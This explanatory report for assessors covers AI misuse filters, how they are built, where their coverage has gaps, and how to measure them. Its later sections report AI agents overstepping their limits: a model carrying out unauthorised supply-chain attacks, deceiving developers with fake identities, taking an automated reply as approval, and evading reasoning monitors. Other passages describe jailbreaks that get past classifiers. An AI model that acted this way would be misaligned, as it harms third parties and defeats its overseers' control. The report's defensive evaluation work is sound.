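A filter can correctly flag harmful text and still fail to block it if the service doesn't act on the flag in time. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, the classifier flagged one participant's harmful text, but a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly a hundred words, after the flag. As a result, the participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. An evaluator should therefore test the whole service and record what reaches the user.

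The filter's simplest action is to block the exchange and return an error, so the user knows something has gone wrong and a business's software can respond automatically.

Fallback to a weaker model is more convenient for someone with a harmless question, who still gets an answer. It limits how capable the help is but doesn't guarantee a refusal. Anthropic's cyber classifiers fired consistently in its tests of cyber ability, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Claude Opus 4.8, the model that takes over. A harmful request still reaches Opus 4.8, and whether the user gets help then depends on that model's ability, its refusals and any filter around it. A developer who uses fallback therefore has to show that the weaker model is safe enough to receive the requests the filter flags.

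Anthropic briefly planned to have Fable 5 still respond when users asked for help developing frontier AI models, but to make its help less effective without telling them. The targets included work on the systems that train large models and the design of AI chips. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

The plan appeared in the system card on 9 June 2026, and AI researchers protested immediately. Critics worried that academics could no longer trust their own tests of the model. In response, Anthropic promised the next evening that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic (2026) rewrote the system card on 11 June, but the company kept the restriction itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users when their ...*, gives two reasons, quoting the company's spokesperson: Anthropic's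 terms forbid using the model to build competing systems, and the company doesn't want to help foreign adversaries catch up in AI.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained its secrecy. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false alarms. In the same statement, Anthropic called this the wrong tradeoff and apologised.

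If the filter had secretly weakened answers instead of visibly blocking them, the claim about false alarms would have been almost impossible to check. Users couldn't have distinguished a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary poor one, so they would have had no reason to complain, and the developer would have lost complaints that help it find mistakes. Outside evaluators would have counted the weakened answers as normal ones and underestimated the model's ability. Visible blocks tell attackers more about the filter, but they also let everyone else work out what it is doing.

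### What each design reads

Filters also differ in how much of an exchange they can use. Five designs are in use or under development.

| Design | What it reads | What it leaves out | Earliest point at which it can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The request | The response | Before the model answers |
| Output classifier | The response so far | The request | While the model is answering |
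| Exchange classifier | The request, then the response alongside it | The model's activations | Before the model answers |
| Activation probe | The model's activations | The text itself | While the model processes the request |
| Reasoning model with a policy | Whatever text the operator gives it, plus the policy | The model's activations | Whenever the operator chooses to run it |

Sharma and colleagues combined an input classifier with an output classifier, either of which could block. Cunningham and colleagues later found that some attacks got past both, because the request and the response each looked harmless alone and were harmful only in combination. Their exchange classifier, which reads the two together, took about 50% more compute to run than the older pair because it used a larger model to check responses.

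A probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier because it reuses numbers that the main model has already computed. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, some 21,000 times as many. Their probe let through almost as few recorded attacks as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which would be a serious drawback if it alone made the final decision.

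Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) report in *Safety Beyond the Interface* that their probe for the open model LLaMA-3.1-8B ran in under a millisecond, while the model typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds to respond. The probe runs alongside the main model, so it needn't lengthen the wait. For separate guard models, they cite delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn, and using an outside service adds network time. Khatri and colleagues overstate the contrast when they write that external filters must wait for a complete response, since the output classifier from Sharma and colleagues scores each token as it appears. They also left jailbreak prompts out of their best-known test set, so their results provide little evidence about determined attackers.

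OpenAI took another approach with gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of reasoning models released in October 2025 with public weights. The operator gives the model a written policy along with the text to check, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. The operator can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model. This suits a small company whose rules change often, or one that has too few examples to train a classifier.

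This flexibility makes filtering slower and sometimes less accurate. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. Sharma and colleagues had earlier compared their trained classifiers with a general model instructed to act as a classifier. The trained classifiers caught more attacks, blocked fewer harmless conversations and needed less computing. The written reasoning from gpt-oss-safeguard can also describe rules that aren't in the policy, so a reviewer shouldn't treat it as a reliable record of why the model flagged something.

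OpenAI handles the delay in its own products by using smaller classifiers to select what its internal version examines. It sometimes runs that version asynchronously, so the user doesn't have to wait for the verdict. This can work for a hateful post that a platform can take down a minute later. It is much weaker protection against an answer that contains weapon instructions, because the user may have read them before the verdict arrives.

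### From Constitutional Classifiers to a two-stage filter

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers showed in early 2025 that a trained filter could stop most jailbreaks, though with noticeable drawbacks. To test a strict prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for one. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

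The team then built a less strict version aimed at chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. It blocked an additional 0.38% of conversations on Claude.ai and raised computing costs by 23.7%. People had spent thousands of hours attacking the earlier, stricter filter by hand, but they had not done the same for this version with its tolerable false-alarm rate.

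Cunningham and colleagues set out to lower the cost. After building the exchange classifier, they put a smaller one in front of it. The small classifier checked everything and passed only suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the traffic, to the larger one. In the final version a probe took over the first check. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well, and the filter combines the two results in log-odds:

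final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Suppose the probe puts the probability of harm at 0.8 and the classifier puts it at 0.4. Their log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41, which combine to 0.58, or a probability of about 0.64. Combining the two scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The team tried the final version on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025, scoring it without blocking anyone. Out of every million exchanges, the probe would have passed about 55,000 to the classifier, and the filter would have blocked about 500. The team compared four designs:

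| Filter | Computing cost, relative to the oldest | Serious attacks found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

An attack counts as serious here if it gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The cost saving is plausible. If the oldest pair of filters still added about 25% to the cost of running the model, as it did in 2025, the newest filter would add only about 1%.

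The evidence is weaker that the newest filter is also the hardest to beat. Testers found one serious attack on it in about 198,000 attempts. If it were no better than the oldest filter, they would have been expected to find three or four, but would still have found one or none about one time in nine. The three newer filters together had eight serious attacks in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. That rate is less than half as high and is stronger evidence of progress, although the filters guarded different models and the test questions changed along the way. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the filter that used two classifiers in sequence, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

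The fall in false alarms is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare a rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but their rebuilt version of the older design blocked only 0.073% of traffic. The newest filter blocks slightly more traffic than the two designs before it.

Anthropic uses the same design for its cyber filters. SC Media described a two-stage filter on Fable 5 at its launch, and Fable 5.1 has one too. A probe passes on any traffic it flags as related to cybersecurity, and a trained language model and the probe then decide together whether to block it.

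An assessor should count a two-stage filter as one safeguard, because it blocks a harmful exchange only if both stages catch it. When an input classifier and an output classifier work side by side, either can stop the exchange. Suppose the probe in a two-stage filter passes 98% of harmful exchanges to the second stage, which blocks 95% of those. The filter then stops 93.1% of harmful exchanges, which is worse than either stage alone. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold, and an evaluator should ask what share of known harmful exchanges it passes on.

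### When a permissive model receives the misses

A model that rarely refuses will give a harmful answer to nearly every harmful request that the filter wrongly lets through, whether the mistake was in the policy, the score or the threshold.

Refusal training doesn't always correct such mistakes either. Sharma and colleagues took a sample of prompts that their testers had written to get past safeguards and reran them against several versions of the system. About 16% succeeded against a helpful-only model, and about 14% against one trained to refuse. Adding an input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The success rate was low even against the helpful-only model because the testers had often altered the questions so much that the answers were of little use.

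The loss of refusals probably matters most when ordinary people ask plainly for something that the policy's author forgot to include. A model with broad refusal training may well recognise such a request as harmful, whereas a permissive model will answer it. A second classifier helps less if it was trained from the same policy. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on the same examples as their other classifiers, using labels from one of those classifiers, so a subject missing from the constitution could be missing from both stages.

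Small adjustments to the threshold are also safety decisions. If a product manager raises the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 in the table of seven requests, the filter stops blocking the programmer who wanted to repair a known flaw, but it also lets through the vague request for ransomware. A model with good refusal training might recognise that request and decline it, but a permissive model will probably write the program.

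## Checking what the filter cannot see or does not cover

A filter can block only what passes through it, and it mostly detects content that resembles its training examples. A test of its miss rate does not cover traffic that bypasses the filter or subjects the tester forgot, so an assessor has to look for these gaps separately.

The table below can serve as the inventory. The assessor should record each answer, who gave it and when, and treat "we don't know" as a gap until someone has tested it.

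| Possible gap | Question for the developer | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Harm outside the policy | Which harmful subjects does the policy leave out? | The policy itself, and test results for subjects it omits |
| Route without a filter | Who can reach the model without passing the filter? | A list of everything that sends requests to the model, with a test request by each route |
| Unfamiliar content | Which file types, lengths and languages does the product accept but the classifier's training lack? | Separate results for each |
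| Harm spread out | How much of a conversation, and of an account's history, does the filter read? | A description of the classifier's input and of any later review |
| Late block | How much can a user receive before a block takes effect? | Recordings of what reached the user |
| Broken filter | What happens to requests when the classifier crashes or gives no verdict? | A trial in which engineers switch it off |
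| Unrequested action | What stops the model from doing harm that no user asked for? | Tests of agents on legitimate assignments |

### Harms that the policy leaves out

Companies build filters for the few harms they consider most severe. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes its classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as focused on a relatively small number of applications. Anthropic accepts that protection is weaker against routes to a weapon that were not its focus, and against projects that need only a little advice.

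Before release, Anthropic checked how much biology the classifiers covered. The classifiers blocked every question from Anthropic's own trial about planning an attack. They also blocked 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test, which examines specialist knowledge of viruses, and 64.6% of WMDP, a public set of questions that stands in for more dangerous ones. Anthropic had not expected 100% on these two public sets because they leave out the most hazardous material. The totals don't show which of the remaining questions Anthropic meant to allow and which the classifiers missed. About 35 of every 100 WMDP questions would reach the model, and a permissive model would try to answer all of them.

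When a filter's policy doesn't cover a kind of request, the filter's records won't show the gap, because the filter is working as designed. One way to find such gaps is to compare the filter's policy, line by line, with the provider's usage policy, which lists what customers may not do. Usage policies generally forbid far more than filters screen for. Only the model's refusals can stop it from answering requests that the usage policy forbids but the filter's policy doesn't cover.

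The assessor has to repeat the comparison whenever the policy changes. After Fable 5's launch, Anthropic rewrote the policy for its biology classifier to allow more harmless uses and retrained the classifier. Anthropic then checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful content and dual-use research. An inventory of the classifier's coverage made at launch would now be out of date.

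### Routes that bypass the filter

A filter on a company's public website does not cover people who reach the model another way, such as the developer's own staff, who use models before release and sometimes with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls, then still being built, to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Anthropic also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of its strongest agents.

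Monitoring of this kind may cover only a sample of exchanges. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the sampling rates for Anthropic's internal monitors, which check for misbehaviour by the model. One monitor covers 25% of the exchanges in which a common coding agent might do something consequential. For other internal API traffic that appears to involve tools, the rate is 0.2%. If a problem showed in ten separate exchanges and the sampling were random, the 25% sample would include at least one of them 94% of the time, and the 0.2% sample 2% of the time. An assessor who is told that internal use "is monitored" should ask for the sampling rate.

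Developers also sell their models through other companies' clouds, where the safeguards may differ. Anthropic's rules required it to document how its models would meet the same standard there. It did so but kept the document confidential, so a business that buys access through a cloud provider has to ask which filter runs there and who receives its alerts.

Trusted access lets some accounts skip the filter. The wrong person could pass the vetting or steal an approved customer's API key, the code that identifies the customer's software. Their traffic would then appear to the developer to come from an approved customer. If the exemption removes only the filter, the model may still refuse that person's requests, but a permissive model rarely will.

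Fine-tuning creates a new version of the model, so the developer has to confirm that the filter runs on it and that any probe still works. Since fine-tuning can weaken refusals, the original model's refusal rate is a poor guide to how much protection remains. Anthropic's safeguards report lists fine-tuning as a form of access that needs a new review before the company offers it.

Stolen or published weights come without the filter, and retraining can remove the model's refusals. A developer who plans to publish a model's weights could leave dangerous material out of its training data. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed this approach for models that work with proteins and found it effective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

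The risk from an unfiltered route depends on what the model can do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (December 2026) describes an AISI test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards disabled. The models had to obtain an administrator's credentials on a simulated company's research network, and both succeeded in every run they completed. A typical success cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. No security team was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, so the result doesn't show that they could break into any well-run company. AISI also didn't measure how much they would help a human attacker. But anyone who found an unfiltered route to either model would have a tool of roughly this ability.

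### Eleven months without biology classifiers

Anthropic disclosed a long gap of this kind in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers against biological weapons did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where people talk to models and rate their responses. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

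The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so reviewers received no flagged conversations and had no reason to suspect anything. One mistake disabled two safeguards, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Dashboards that counted only blocks and flags would have shown no sign of a problem.

Once Anthropic learned of the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during those months. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757, and deliberate safety testing accounted for all but 62 of the rest. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. That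 seems reasonable, but the search covered only what people asked, so it may have missed some harmless-looking questions that received dangerous answers.

Anthropic normally trains its models to refuse as well, so the model would probably have refused some requests from a contractor who wanted help with a weapon. If the same setting had been switched on for a permissive model, 50,000 loosely vetted people would have had almost unrestricted use of it.

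In May 2025, the month this gap opened, Anthropic promised in its safeguards report to list the deployed models on each product surface and to test that the safeguards worked consistently across them. But the human-feedback platforms weren't products, and Anthropic later acknowledged that its February 2026 risk report had not included them among the places where misuse could happen. It has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and it now thinks other, similar gaps are more likely. An inventory that starts from a list of products will leave out anything the company doesn't sell, so it is safer to start from the computers that run the model and trace every source of requests.

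In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biology classifiers to block harmful content. Anthropic learned of this from an outsider's tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

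Even a deliberate search can be incomplete. In July 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and disclosed three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. In August, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, the company found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. An assessor should ask how the developer compiled its list of routes and whether anyone has checked it against a second source.

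### Files, images, long documents and less common languages

A product may accept content that its classifier can't process. *WildGuard*, a safety classifier from the Allen Institute for AI that is included in Mozilla.ai's software library, takes one text request and, if the operator supplies it, the response. A service that also accepts photographs needs another way to check them. If it converts images to text first, the classifier can't check anything lost in the conversion.

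Even when the classifier receives a whole data file, it may not recognise what the file describes, as probably happened in the LatchBio tasks where only an attached sequence revealed a toxin.

A long document can exceed what a classifier can process at once, especially when the classifier is smaller than the model it protects. The service then has to shorten the document, split it or reject it. Shortening it leaves part of it unchecked, and splitting it can separate passages that are harmful only together. Rejecting it is safest, but customers who pay for a model that can read long contracts won't keep accepting rejections.

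If a filter has too few training examples in a less common language, developers can translate the ones they have, but translations may not read like native speakers' writing. The main model may still handle the language well enough to give useful help.

An unusually low block rate for one type of content can mean that the filter can't see or doesn't cover that content, or that the people who send it rarely ask for anything harmful. The evaluator can't tell which from ordinary traffic, so they need a set of harmful and harmless requests for each type of content the product accepts.

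A model trained to refuse has an advantage here because it has to interpret the content to answer. If it can interpret a photograph well enough to give dangerous advice about it, it may also recognize why it should refuse. But refusal training can have the same gaps as the classifier's training, so the filter-off test should use the same requests.

### Harm spread over many requests or accounts

Anthropic assumes in its safeguards report that a person without expert training would need dozens of answers, over weeks or months, to make real progress towards a weapon. A classifier that checks one exchange at a time may flag none of them. Anthropic expects its classifiers to catch this pattern, because it designed them to block harmful help obtained through harmless-looking questions. To check that claim, evaluators need test cases that follow a whole project, because separate questions can't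 show whether the filter detects harmful help spread across many exchanges.

The assessor should find out what the classifier receives, which might be the latest message, the whole conversation or a summary of the account's history. *WildGuard*, for example, has one field for the request and one for the response. An operator could put a whole conversation into the request field, but the classifier has no access to anything the operator leaves out.

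A model with good refusal training may detect where a conversation is leading, as Mythos 5 did with the influence campaign, but it has no access to what the same person asked in another conversation or under another name. When harm is spread across conversations or accounts, a model that refuses helps little more than a permissive one, and the developer has to rely on reviewing accounts afterwards.

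That review needs records that go back far enough, and the 30-day retention period for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is too short for a project lasting several months. If nothing in the first month attracts attention, the early conversations may be gone by the time later ones look suspicious. An assessor can compare the retention period with the length of such a project without access to the filter.

### Text that reaches the user before the block

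Khatri and colleagues describe a cautious arrangement in which the user receives nothing until the response filter has approved the model's whole answer. Chat services commonly avoid this wait by showing the answer as the model writes it.

When the service shows text immediately, the filter's delay determines how much the user receives before the service can stop the answer. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a delay of 1.43 seconds, the longest that Khatri and colleagues cite for a guard model, would let through about 70 tokens, or perhaps 50 words. That hardly matters if those words only introduce a long explanation, but they could contain the one quantity or web address that the user wanted.

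A service can hold back each piece of text until it has been checked, which delays the answer slightly but does not make the user wait for all of it. With agents, the check has to finish before a tool runs, because blocking the agent's report of an action does not recall a sent email or restore a deleted database.

The service's own log isn't enough to test for late blocks, because it may record an answer as blocked even when half of it had already appeared. The same delay does much less damage with a model that refuses at the start than with a permissive one, because there is no harmful text to leak.

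### When the filter stops working

A classifier can crash, run out of memory or take too long to respond. When that happens, a system that fails open lets requests through unchecked, while one that fails closed blocks them until the classifier works again. A few lines of error-handling code often determine which of these happens, and the people who wrote them may not have thought of it as a safety decision.

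Mozilla.ai's library makes *WildGuard* fail closed in one such case. The classifier writes its verdict as text, which the library must interpret. If the verdict on the request is missing, or the library can't interpret the verdict on a response, it marks the exchange as unsafe and records a reading error. But this protects the service only while the library is running. If the library itself reports an error, as it does when it receives a list instead of a single text, the surrounding program has to handle it. If a programmer has set that program to ignore errors and continue, the whole service fails open.

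When a system fails closed, an hour-long filter outage cuts off harmless customers too, and they complain at once. Failing open can go unnoticed, because customers keep getting answers and the only sign may be a sudden drop in blocks. A company that hears only from its customers will therefore feel pressure to choose failing open, the less safe design. Falling back to a weaker model keeps part of the service running, but is safe only if that model is safe without the filter.

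In 2025, Anthropic said that if its output classifiers went down, harmful requests might produce an error or might be answered. It expected the second outcome to be rare and described it as somewhat like a period in which universal jailbreaks were available, but worse. One reason to consider it worse is that users need no skill to take advantage of it.

Failing open is less dangerous when the model itself tends to refuse, because it would still decline many plainly harmful requests while the filter is down. For a permissive model, failing closed is the only defensible default where the harm would be severe. Engineers can check how the service fails by stopping the classifier, slowing it down and making it return an unreadable verdict in a closed environment, then recording what the service does each time. They should repeat the test after any change to the surrounding software.

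### Actions that nobody requested

Developers design misuse filters for cases where a person wants something harmful. An agent can also do harm while working on a legitimate task, for example by attacking another company's computers because that seems the quickest way to finish. A filter that screens only the user's request will miss this, because the request itself is harmless. For GPT-6 Astra, its model with critical cybersecurity abilities, OpenAI separates the danger that malicious people may use the model from the danger that the model may take unauthorised actions of its own.

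AISI tested for the second danger before Astra's public release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI switched off Astra's cyber classifiers and gave it a security test in a simulated environment. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people use. Astra completed one against targets outside the test's scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed such an attack.

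These figures describe the model without its usual protection. OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block this behaviour, and a classifier that reads an agent's commands can flag an attack whether or not a user asked for it. The test doesn't show how many of the attacks the classifiers would have stopped, so 29.2% can't be taken as the rate for the product that customers use. The model may also have behaved differently because it detected that it was in a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of its findings.

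Earlier in 2026, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. It found that in ten runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations on the live internet without authorisation. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. The incident shows that this behaviour isn't confined to simulations, but a single challenge can't show how common it is in ordinary use.

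In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both this result and AISI's can be correct, because OpenAI summarised many kinds of restriction, while AISI examined one serious kind of attack. An assessor whose customers will give agents access to code and the internet should pay more attention to AISI's test.

Ordinary refusal training would have helped little, since it teaches a model to decline harmful requests and there were none here. How the model behaves when it reaches the limits of its instructions matters more. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took that as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A model that refuses most harmful requests may still overstep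 in this way, and a permissive model isn't necessarily more likely to do so. The inventory therefore needs a separate test that gives the model legitimate assignments with clear limits.

Agents also need a different safeguard. OpenAI monitors Astra for risky actions wherever the model works as an agent, including in training and evaluation. The monitors read the reasoning the model writes before it acts and can trigger a security response to interrupt it. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade this monitoring, mainly in tests where they were told to try. An assessor should therefore ask what else limits the agent, such as restrictions on the systems it can reach.

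### Working out the coverage

Once the assessor knows which routes lack a filter, they can calculate the effect on the whole service. Suppose a filter stops 98% of the harmful requests it checks but runs on only 90% of traffic. If harmful requests are spread evenly across the traffic, the filter stops 0.98 × 0.90 = 88.2% of them.

Here is the same calculation for a made-up service that receives 1,000 harmful requests:

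| Route | Harmful requests | Filter running? | Stopped | Reach the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website and app | 550 | Yes | 539 | 11 |
| Main API | 350 | Yes | 343 | 7 |
| Cloud resale | 60 | No | 0 | 60 |
| Exempted accounts | 30 | No | 0 | 30 |
| Internal tools | 10 | No | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 882 | 118 |

A developer who tested only the website would expect 20 harmful requests to reach the model, but the real number is 118. Of these, 100 never passed through a filter. Improving the classifier's catch rate from 98% to 99% would stop nine more requests, while running the existing classifier on the cloud resale route would stop about 59 more.

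On the three unfiltered routes, a model that refuses 90% of the 100 requests answers ten, while a permissive model that refuses 10% answers 90. Up to 18 more harmful answers could come from requests that the filter checked but missed. The totals don't show how many of those 18 requests the model would refuse, because the filter and the model may fail on the same ones.

The 90% in this calculation should be the share of harmful requests that pass through the filter, which may differ from the share of all traffic that does. People who want harmful help have a reason to look for an unfiltered route, and some will find one. If 300 of the 1,000 harmful requests came by unfiltered routes, the filter would stop 98% of the other 700, or 686, even though it ran on 90% of all traffic. If the unfiltered traffic instead came only from a few well-supervised researchers, the filter could stop close to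 98% of all harmful requests.

Developers rarely know how harmful requests divide among routes, especially where nobody keeps logs. An assessor can start by assuming that they divide in the same proportions as overall traffic, then repeat the calculation with two or three times as many harmful requests on the unfiltered routes. Doubling that number to 200 lowers the share stopped to 78.4%. Subjects outside the filter's policy need a separate line with a stopping rate of zero, because averaging them with the rest would hide that the filter doesn't protect against them.

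## Measuring how much the filter stops

For the traffic that does go through a filter, an assessor needs to know the filter's miss rate, which is the share of harmful requests it lets through, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless requests it blocks. A service's log can't supply either rate, because it records the filter's decisions but not whether they were right. The assessor therefore has to test the filter with requests that experts have already labelled as harmful or harmless.

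A third measure, precision, is the share of blocked requests that were harmful. It matters most to the people who review blocks, because it determines how much of what they read will be harmless.

Published tests often express miss rates and false-alarm rates in other terms. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* reports recall, the share of unsafe content that a filter catches, and specificity, the share of safe content that it allows. A recall of 95% is a miss rate of 5%, and a specificity of 99.6% is a false-alarm rate of 0.4%.

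### Ten harmful requests in a million

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 10 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of harmful requests and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. On average, the results look like this:

| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | 4,000 | 995,990 | 999,990 |

The filter raises about 4,000 false alarms for every 9.5 harmful requests it catches, so its precision is 0.24%. A reviewer would have to read about 420 blocked requests to find one that was harmful. Both error rates are low, but harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to one, so wrongly blocking even a small share of them produces far more false alarms than catches.

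The same filter has very different precision when harmful requests are more common:

| Harmful requests per million | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 4,000 | 0.24% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 3,996 | 19% |
| 500,000 | 475,000 | 2,000 | 99.6% |

The last row resembles a typical benchmark, where about half the requests are harmful. A vendor's figure of 99.6% precision on such a test may be accurate, but in a customer's ordinary traffic nearly every block will still be a false alarm. The customer should ask for the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, then use them to calculate precision from an estimate of how much of their own traffic is harmful. They also shouldn't close an account because of a single block.

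Overall accuracy is even less useful. The filter in the example is right 99.6% of the time, but one that blocked nothing would be right 99.999% of the time.

Reviewers can also learn very little about misses from the number of blocks. If the classifier stopped recognising harmful requests but kept making its usual false alarms, blocks per million would fall from about 4,010 to 4,000, and nobody would notice. Reviewers can't find the misses by reading a random sample of what the filter allowed either, because with half a miss in every 996,000 allowed requests, they would have to read about two million to find one. Evidence on misses therefore has to come from labelled test sets and from people who deliberately attack the filter.

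An assessor should also check what a published rate counts. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions, on average. A session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and blocks fell on them at random, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. A rival that reported blocking 1% of requests would look more lenient than Fable 5 if a reader compared it with the 5% figure, but stricter if they compared it with the 0.26% figure. Both figures include correct blocks, so neither is a false-alarm rate.

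Some comparisons reduce everything to one number. Artificial Analysis, which worked with NVIDIA, ranks filters by F1, a kind of average of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 has the same weakness as precision. A filter with a 5% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would have an F1 of 0.94 on XSTest, a public set with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. On ToxicChat, where about 7% of some 5,000 prompts are toxic, the same filter would score 0.73. Artificial Analysis averages the F1 scores from three such sets, which is a reasonable way to compare filters tested on the same prompts. But a developer can't tell from the average how many harmful requests will reach the model, so Artificial Analysis also publishes recall and specificity separately. The test included NVIDIA's own filters, though Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently.

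### The Jev filter in front of a permissive model

Most filter benchmarks test the classifier alone. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, November 2026) tested a filter together with the model behind it. The filter was Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability instead of a written reply. The model behind it was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model that answered most harmful prompts.

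The harmful prompts came from two public sets. AdvBench has 520 blunt requests for harmful help. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts that are closer to the boundary between safe and unsafe, and 250 safe prompts that use alarming words in innocent questions, such as how best to choke an opponent in judo.

Without the filter, the model answered 349 of the AdvBench prompts and 178 of the unsafe XSTest prompts, or 527 of 720 (73%). Jev then blocked every prompt to which it gave a probability of harm of at least 0.5:

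| Prompts | Total | Filter blocked | Model refused | Model answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (harmful) | 520 | 517 | 1 | 2 |
| XSTest-unsafe | 200 | 181 | 4 | 15 |
| XSTest-safe | 250 | 24 | 3 | 223 |

The filter let through 22 of the 720 harmful prompts, a miss rate of 3.1%. The model refused five of these and answered the other 17, or 2.4% of all the harmful prompts. The study's headline figure is 2.4%, which is right for this service but slightly overstates how much the filter stops, because a model that never refused would have answered all 22.

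The 3.1% miss rate is an average of two very different results. Jev missed 0.6% of the AdvBench prompts and 9.5% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, about 16 times the rate. If the two sets had been the same size, the combined miss rate would have been 5%. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (0.2% to 1.7% for AdvBench and 6.2% to 14.4% for XSTest).

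Jev did better on AdvBench because those prompts state their purpose openly. It gave them an average score of 0.98, compared with 0.87 for the unsafe XSTest prompts and 0.14 for the safe ones. Because the AdvBench scores are so close to 1, almost any threshold catches nearly all of those prompts. Cognetti and Krishnamachari warn that testing on AdvBench alone may make a filter look more robust than it is. AdvBench has also been public since 2023, so a classifier's developer may have trained on it or on something very similar.

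Neither set shows what happens when someone rewords a blocked request. Direct prompts are still worth including, because many people will ask directly and a permissive model will help them. A high miss rate on AdvBench would be a good reason to reject a filter, though a low one shows only that the filter catches the most obvious requests.

The false-alarm rate has the opposite bias. Jev blocked 24 of the 250 safe prompts (9.6%), but those prompts were chosen to sound dangerous, such as "What is suicide?" The rate would probably be far lower on ordinary conversations. A developer needs to test the filter both on ordinary conversations, to estimate how many customers it will annoy, and on safe prompts that sound dangerous, to find out which legitimate subjects it handles badly.

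The labels were imperfect too. Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted any non-empty reply as an answer if it contained none of 14 typical refusal phrases. One of them read a random 40 of the 527 answers that the unfiltered model gave to harmful prompts and judged 34 to be harmful and six safe. At that rate, about 450 of the 527 would be harmful. The model was also small, and its replies stopped at 120 tokens, perhaps 90 words, so few of them could have been much use to a criminal, which makes the study better evidence about the filter than about the danger of the answers.

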